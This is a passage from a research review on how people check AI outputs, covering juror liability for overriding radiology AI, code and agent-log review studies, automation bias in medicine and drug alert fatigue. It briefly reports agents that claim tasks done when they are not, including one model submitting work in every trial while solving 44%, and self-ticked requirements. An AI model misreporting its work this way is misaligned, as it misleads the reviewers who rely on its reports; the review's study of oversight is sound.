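| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for making the same mistake without any AI. In the brain-bleed case, overruling the AI raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points. Telling jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false eliminated this increase. In the cancer case, the same information made much less difference.

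Knowing the false-alarm rate helps jurors see how the decision looked at the time. If half the alarms are false, a radiologist who accepts them all is wrong half the time. But a lawsuit about a missed bleed only concerns an override that turned out badly, so the radiologist gets no credit for correctly dismissing false alarms. Baird describes the result in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist can avoid that risk by ordering another scan, but the patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up.

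A similar pressure affects treatment decisions. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that in US experiments, lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. It also cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims in which AI use was a possible factor.

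Overriding an AI seems easier to defend, even when the override is mistaken, if the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up study from March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53% did. The extra reading takes time on every scan, including those where the radiologist and the AI agree.

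Jurors in these experiments read short descriptions and didn't hear from expert witnesses, so the percentages wouldn't apply in a courtroom. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial. Fear of blame can still influence a radiologist who never goes to court, and a hospital can reduce that fear cheaply by recording the AI's false-alarm rate with each override.

### Making acceptance harder instead

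Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes accepting the AI's answer harder instead of making overriding it easier. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three versions, in which people had to ask for the AI's suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced wrong acceptances most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

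Employers can also pay for independent judgement. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, the ideal bonus for a correct independent answer is the effort of solving the case divided by the person's chance of getting it right. For someone who is right 85% of the time and whose effort is worth 10, the bonus is about 11.8. With that bonus, this person does best by accepting the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely as they are to be right. But an employer rarely knows either number for a particular case, and people can game a fixed bonus, as many did in the experiment.

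Making acceptance five minutes slower has the same effect on a reviewer who has already found an error as making rejection five minutes faster, but it takes far more of the company's time. If one output in twenty is wrong, slower acceptance adds 475 minutes across the 95 good outputs in every hundred. Even if the delay led reviewers to catch all five errors, each catch would save 80 minutes after subtracting the time spent on rejection, or 400 in total. Faster rejection adds no time to the review of good outputs.

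Friction is more useful when a wrong acceptance does more damage. If each error wasted 1,000 minutes, catching the same five errors would save a net 4,900 minutes. Friction may also affect people who approve without looking, who might not notice that rejecting has become easier.

But people get used to friction. AI agents already interrupt users with requests for approval, which leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, which would let the faulty retry loop through. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue for friction at selected points. A company could require independent review of changes to payment code but not to a help page, while keeping rejection easy for both.

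### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can intervene in the system's operation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. These uses include recruitment, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains. The rules for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval, will follow in 2028.

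Article 14 guarantees that reviewers can override an AI, but it doesn't limit how much effort that takes. Suppose a recruiter can remove a candidate from an AI's shortlist with one click, but has to fill in a two-page form to add someone the AI rejected. Both overrides are possible, but the recruiter will probably correct far fewer of the AI's wrong rejections. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, attributes it partly to late technical standards. Those standards could require suppliers to measure how long it takes to override an output compared with accepting it.

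## Does cheaper checking find more errors? Evidence from code and agent review

Limiting how long an override takes would help reviewers who have already found an error. Most reviewers still have to find one, and it is less certain that saving them effort helps them do so. If a check that took 2 minutes now takes 30 seconds, a reviewer could check four outputs in the time one used to take, and reject more of the wrong ones. The reviewer could instead check the same outputs as before and approve them sooner.

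The decision model is biased toward the first outcome because it lowers c, the checking cost, while holding d, the chance that a check finds an error, at 0.6. In practice, a check may be quick because it omits the step that would have exposed the error, in which case both c and d fall.

Counting rejections can't show whether easier checking finds more errors, because people also reject outputs without looking at them, as with the neglected agent changes on GitHub. Researchers therefore deliberately add errors, called *seeded errors*, to the material so they know what reviewers should find.

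### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, the code failed its automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. In the rest, the code passed every check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants had to get a passing result to finish a task, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

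People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Running the automatic checks took one click, so c was close to zero. But Dissanayake and colleagues had chosen silent defects that these checks couldn't catch, so d was zero too. One participant ran the checks and some test cases and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". An agent's announcement that it has finished can also be poor evidence that the work is correct. In a test of four models on 50 tasks, Jarmak reports, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

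Most people did more than click, but the billing task shows why that often wasn't enough. The agent had to write code that added up a member's approved charges, subtracted refunds and left out cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the total came to $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code wouldn't necessarily expose this. Even a sensible test, such as trying a cancelled charge, could give the right result. The defect showed up only when someone tested a refund or read that part of the code.

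Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they made a targeted check (65%) and in 2 of the 31 where they didn't (6%). With these rates as d in the decision model and the original invented figures for everything else, a targeted check is worth up to 2.6 minutes of the reviewer's time, and a generic one is worth about 15 seconds.

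Some of that gap surely reflects who made the targeted checks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The table also includes five tasks in which people produced the evidence, such as a wrong total on the screen, but didn't see what it meant. Reviewers in that position need help interpreting the result more than they need a faster way to get it.

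Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged classes when one ended exactly when the next began. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers picked.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. They targeted their checks better and more often understood the results, but were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, which they had done in over 90% of tasks from the start. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant described learning that there "might be a trap in the questions".

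People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer figure includes the time spent fixing it. In the decision model's original example, even a perfect check is worth only 4 minutes, so skipping five extra minutes of checking on routine code would be reasonable. Those five minutes would be worthwhile on payment code that could lose ten times as much.

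### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people check an agent's work more closely after it visibly fails, and that a single success may be enough to end this closer scrutiny. When a task with a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%).

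I would be a poor bet to build a review process on the 9.1%, which comes from six people.

The 9% fix rate would also be hard to explain as a warning that wore off. People fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the warning had faded, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, not 9%. Either one correct result made people less careful than they had been at the start, or these six people were unusual. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

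### Reviewing what an agent did

A reviewer can run an agent's code, but an agent that searches the web leaves an answer and a long log of pages, clicks and notes, so the reviewer depends much more on how the interface presents them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

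In the first study, people used the existing interface, which shows every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

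The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text summary cited screenshots for its claims. A checklist gave the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Each person judged two wrong answers and one correct answer with each display.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
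|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correct answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Seconds spent on a wrong answer | 427 | 294 | 542 |

People found the most errors with the checklist, but they also took longest with it. They went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. If saving effort helped people find errors, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also came with different questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

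Participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart might show that the agent looked up reviews for six hikes, which is sensible, without showing that it misread one of the reviews.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the log alone. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two judgements came from:

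| | Log alone | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster but didn't catch more of them, and they felt more confident when they missed one. With 12 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real improvement or decline in accuracy.

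The ticks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

The listed assumptions were popular, and two people in the second study used them to find errors. For the faulty retry loop, the line "only one copy of the program retries each request" would be far more useful than a tick beside "prevents overload". But no study tested the assumptions separately from the rest of the checklist. An agent can also list only the assumptions it recognises, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was missing.

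Agents' logs often contain better grounds for rejection than a tick. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An interface could show reviewers this evidence, but finding it would be harder in practice than in this study, where the annotating model already knew that the run had failed.

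### Starting from an AI's review

Another way to save reviewers effort is to give them a finished review to edit. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals, who completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a list of every planted issue, which they believed an AI had written.

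| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded issues on average, so developers who started from them added very little. If they had kept those issues and searched the rest of the code as well as they did alone, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of roughly 71%.

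That calculation assumes that GPT-4 and the developers tend to find different issues. If they find the same ones, the result would be 50% even if the developers searched as thoroughly as they would alone. But the developers' comments suggest that their search did narrow. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review, and the second group mostly stayed near the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned. The errors GPT-4 missed included a serious one, in which a function for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8.

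The extra issues in the GPT-4 group were mostly minor, but someone still has to read and answer the comments about them. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The seeded issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6.

Neither kind of help saved time. Reviews took longer even with the complete list, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, though the differences could be due to chance. A current model would find more than 42% of the issues, and the results for the complete list suggest that people would then report more real problems without finishing sooner. Reviewers would still have to find any issues the model missed, after spending their attention on other parts of the code.

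Tufano and colleagues recommend bringing in the AI's review only after the person has finished theirs, but developers may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred a version of the AI tool that gave them its review at the start over one that answered questions on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. It doesn't show which version helps them find more errors.

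### Telling reviewers what to look for

A single comment can have a very different effect from a finished review. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to look for bugs in a short piece of Java code. Some of them saw a comment about one bug, apparently left by an earlier reviewer. The code also contained a second bug of the same kind and one of a different kind.

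In one version, the comment was about a value that might be missing, which would crash the program. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect other code to have ruled it out. With the comment, 13 of 21 people found the second bug of that kind, compared with 2 of 17 without it. In the other version, the comment was about an unusual input that made the program return a wrong answer. Reviewers look for such bugs anyway, and the comment made no clear difference.

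Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to distract people from the other kind of bug, but they found no significant evidence that it did. In the missing-value version, 14 of the 21 people with the comment (67%) found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 without it (82%). The difference could be chance, but with only 38 people, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance.

An instruction can have a similar effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java with two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Reviewers with no special instructions found the logging flaw 3% of the time and the MD5 flaw 21% of the time. When the researchers said they were interested in security, reviewers found the flaws 46% and 61%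 of the time.

Two other groups got the same instruction and a security checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had only seven, all relevant to this code. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, even though both included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

So most of the benefit came from a one-sentence instruction that takes a few seconds to read. Among reviewers who didn't get it, common reasons for missing the flaws were that they were concentrating on something else or didn't know enough. Some thought security was somebody else's job. The instruction directs reviewers' attention to security and makes it their job, but it can't supply missing knowledge, which may be why about half the flaws still got through.

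Braz and colleagues removed as many other problems from the code as they could, so their experiment can't show what reviewers stopped looking for. A company that told reviewers to focus on security in every change might miss fewer security errors but more errors of other kinds. The instruction makes more sense for changes that handle passwords or payments.

### Order and size

Reviewers also find different errors when they read the same code in a different order. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) compared developers who read a change's tests before its main code with developers who didn't. Those who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion in the main code, but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug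 if its file came near the start of the review.

Changing the order of files takes no extra time, but it probably redirects reviewers' attention without increasing it. This is still worthwhile if the current order is arbitrary. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of AI-written changes that span several files, describes reviewers' effort as spread without regard to risk. If the file with the retry loop comes twelfth because the files are sorted alphabetically, moving it to the top is an easy improvement.

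The order matters more in a long change, where more of the code comes late. The direct evidence on length is weaker. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the odds of finding a seeded issue in one of the longest programs (426 or 509 lines, depending on the language) were about an eighth of those in a much shorter one (75 or 164 lines). But the programs differed in other ways, and the other long program showed no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reviewers' working memory was related to how well they found defects spread across several places. The double payment is one such defect, because each copy of the program looks fine by itself. An agent that splits a large change into smaller ones might make it easier to review, but could also put the two halves of such a defect in separate reviews.

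### Moving effort or replacing it

One way to judge a tool that saves effort is by whether people still find errors it doesn't point out. GPT-4's reviews did badly by this measure because developers added so little to them. Passing checks also did badly whenever people took them as proof that the code was right. Both gave reviewers a conclusion to agree with, so they searched less for errors themselves.

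The security instruction and the comment about missing values directed reviewers where to look, but reviewers still had to check for themselves, and neither gave a conclusion about the rest of the code. Both greatly improved detection of errors that reviewers usually skip, though neither experiment can rule out worse detection elsewhere. The linked checklist also directed people to the evidence, which they reached faster through its links, but its ticks gave them the conclusion that the agent had met the requirements.

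A designer could apply this to the message "all tests passed", which is true of the faulty retry loop but encourages the reviewer to stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface should also make clear what the passing tests establish and which requirements they leave out. For the loop, it could add "no test runs two copies of the program". The reviewer would then know to write that test, which would expose the double payment. The added line should come from requirements that someone wrote before the agent started work, because an agent that overlooked the second copy once could easily overlook it again.

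## Do reviewers reject bad advice without losing good advice? Evidence from medicine

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch leaves out the good advice they reject. Suppose a doctor follows 95% of an AI's correct diagnoses and 60% of its wrong ones. After a general warning about AI mistakes, the rates fall to 75% and 40%. The doctor now catches more errors, but the gap between the two rates is still 35 percentage points. By this rough measure, the doctor has become more willing to reject advice but no better at telling wrong advice from right. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the doctor now rejects 18 more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones in every hundred cases.

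Making rejection easier could have the same effect. Medical researchers have found that some radiologists accept wrong readings and some prescribers dismiss correct warnings.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

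| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have built the radiologists' trust, although the many errors that followed could have reduced it.

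The drop doesn't isolate the harm from wrong suggestions, though. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers didn't compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised scores on the other images, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with.

Measuring how much doctors defer to AI requires a baseline, because they may make the same mistakes without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. An AI assistant listened to all 260 consultations, but its suggestions appeared on the doctor's screen in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared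 with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Doctors would therefore have made most of these mistakes anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

Other studies with a baseline found clearer harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

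An AI that misses something can do more damage, because it gives the reader nothing to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The AI's mistake reduced their search, as GPT-4's reviews seem to have done with code.

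### Explanations and training

Regulators have suggested that explanations would help clinicians notice such mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever a patient was 80 or older.

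Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the model biased by age, the heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. In principle, this highlighting gave clinicians a good reason to reject the advice.

| | AI's answer alone | AI's answer with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, change from 73.0% baseline | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
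| Biased model, change from baseline | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heatmap over the bones shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but it doesn't rule out pneumonia, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis from the X-ray, the symptoms and the laboratory results.

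Based on these averages, the benefit from the standard model would roughly cancel out the harm from the biased one if about 20% of the advice were biased without heatmaps, or about 33% with them. These estimates are too imprecise to show that heatmaps make an AI safer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) cites a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

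Training doctors to evaluate AI doesn't solve the problem either. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

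Physicians who received only unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with errors in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the course helped.

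Clinical experience seems to protect people from bad AI advice more than a short course does, at least in some tasks. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

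The juniors didn't trust the AI blindly. Their median confidence was 4 out of 5 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones, compared with 5 and 1 for the seniors. The juniors seem to have sensed a problem but known too little to act on it, so an easier way to override the AI would hardly have helped them.

### Dismissing right warnings

Prescribers have the opposite problem with the warnings they see when they order a risky drug. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI, but prescribers still have to decide whether to follow a computer's advice.

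Doctors usually lose good advice when they reject bad advice. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two university hospitals where doctors overrode 1,183 of 1,302 allergy alerts (91%). In another study, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports override rates from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%.

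Most of these overrides are reasonable. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that warnings in one system were often correct about the drug but irrelevant to the patient. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million warnings about harmful drug effects in 2014, about 5.5 million (10%) of them inappropriately.

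Doctors can be right about 90% of their overrides and still lose much of the good advice. Suppose they override 90 of every 100 alerts, and a tenth of those overrides, or nine, are mistakes. Even if all ten alerts they accepted were valid, they would have rejected nine of the 19 valid alerts, or nearly half. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from different studies, but it shows why researchers need to know what happened to the valid alerts as well as how many overrides were justified.

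The same national estimate attributes about 196,600 adverse drug events to the inappropriate dismissals, or roughly one for every 290 alerts dismissed. If considering each of those alerts properly took an extra 30 seconds, doctors would spend almost two and a half hours for every event they might prevent. Many patients would think that worthwhile, but a doctor in a busy clinic sees hundreds of interruptions and may never learn which one mattered.

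Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may become desensitised to an alert because they keep seeing it. *Using shared clinical decision support* reports their finding that attention to each alert fell as the number of alerts per visit rose. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) described losing trust after too many false alarms and eventually overriding most alerts, appropriate or not.

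The people who choose the alerts have different incentives from the doctors who receive them. In the same interviews, those responsible for governance were most worried that an alert would fail to appear when it should. False alarms affect them little, while the doctor has to deal with every one. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a medical centre where staff saw an average of 48 alerts per admission and a later review judged 92% of them insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. If the redesign kept the four or so significant alerts per admission, the share worth reading rose from 8% to about a third.

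In the earlier example, flagging uncertain AI outputs made checking worthwhile even though four out of five flagged outputs were right. A reviewer who knows the error rate should keep checking them, but hospital experience suggests that many reviewers would stop after months of false alarms.

More specific warnings may help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process drugs such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the rate was the same in 2024 as in 2020. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient hadn't. Prior use is relevant, so this pattern looks more like judgement than habit. But prior use doesn't prove that the drug was safe, so some of those overrides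 may have been wrong.

Ranking alerts by severity also changes how people respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders (517 of 52,146). These figures don't show how many of the prescriptions were wrong, but most of the reminders probably only got people used to dismissing messages.

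### Reviewing a language model's diagnosis

Doctors can also neglect good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected the right answer, but others may never have seen it because they asked GPT-4 poor questions.

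Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured both kinds of mistake more directly. They recruited 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct:

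| | Diagnosis alone | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

For the ranked list, the figures refer to agreement with the first diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list accepted more wrong diagnoses and fewer right ones than those who saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. This result counts against showing alternatives, but the list differed from the display Miller proposed. Miller's display doesn't rank the options, and it gives the evidence against each one.

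The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The table only weakly supports that, because people who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as people who saw a diagnosis alone, though they were somewhat better at accepting right ones. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases versus 75%), but the group's accuracy advantage remained in an analysis that accounted for this.

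GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have lost more correct answers by rejecting its right diagnoses than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in fact-checking when the AI was confident.

A rating from other models may improve on that. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning.

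Half of the recommendations were sound, so rejecting more of them across the board would probably not have produced this gain. However, the published result doesn't separate sound recommendations from unsound ones, so the lights could have reduced wrong acceptances while causing some wrong rejections. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to recognise than the mistakes that language models naturally share. If the AI is rarely wrong, a red light could often be a false alarm.

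### The AMIE trial

The most realistic test of reviewing a language model's work used real patients' records and did not alter the model's mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) studied AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Two general cardiologists assessed each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one with AMIE's assessment and a chat window, the other without either. Heart specialists then rated both assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

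The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The cardiologists therefore gained more from AMIE's good advice than they lost by accepting any bad advice.

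The cardiologists reported a likely clinically significant hallucination, a claim with no basis in the patient's data, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses (seven of 107). This isn't AMIE's true error rate, because the cardiologists could report only the hallucinations they noticed, and some of their reports concerned diagnoses that contradicted their own opinion, where AMIE might have been right. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists identified most hallucinations, but nobody independently counted the ones they missed.

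In the individual cases, cardiologists could reject AMIE's errors because they could check its output against the patient's records. AMIE reported that one patient had excess muscle ridges in the left side of the heart, but these didn't appear in the imaging report. In another case, AMIE received two different measurements of how well a heart was pumping, without their dates, and reported that one must be wrong. The cardiologist found from the patient's chart that both were correct, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

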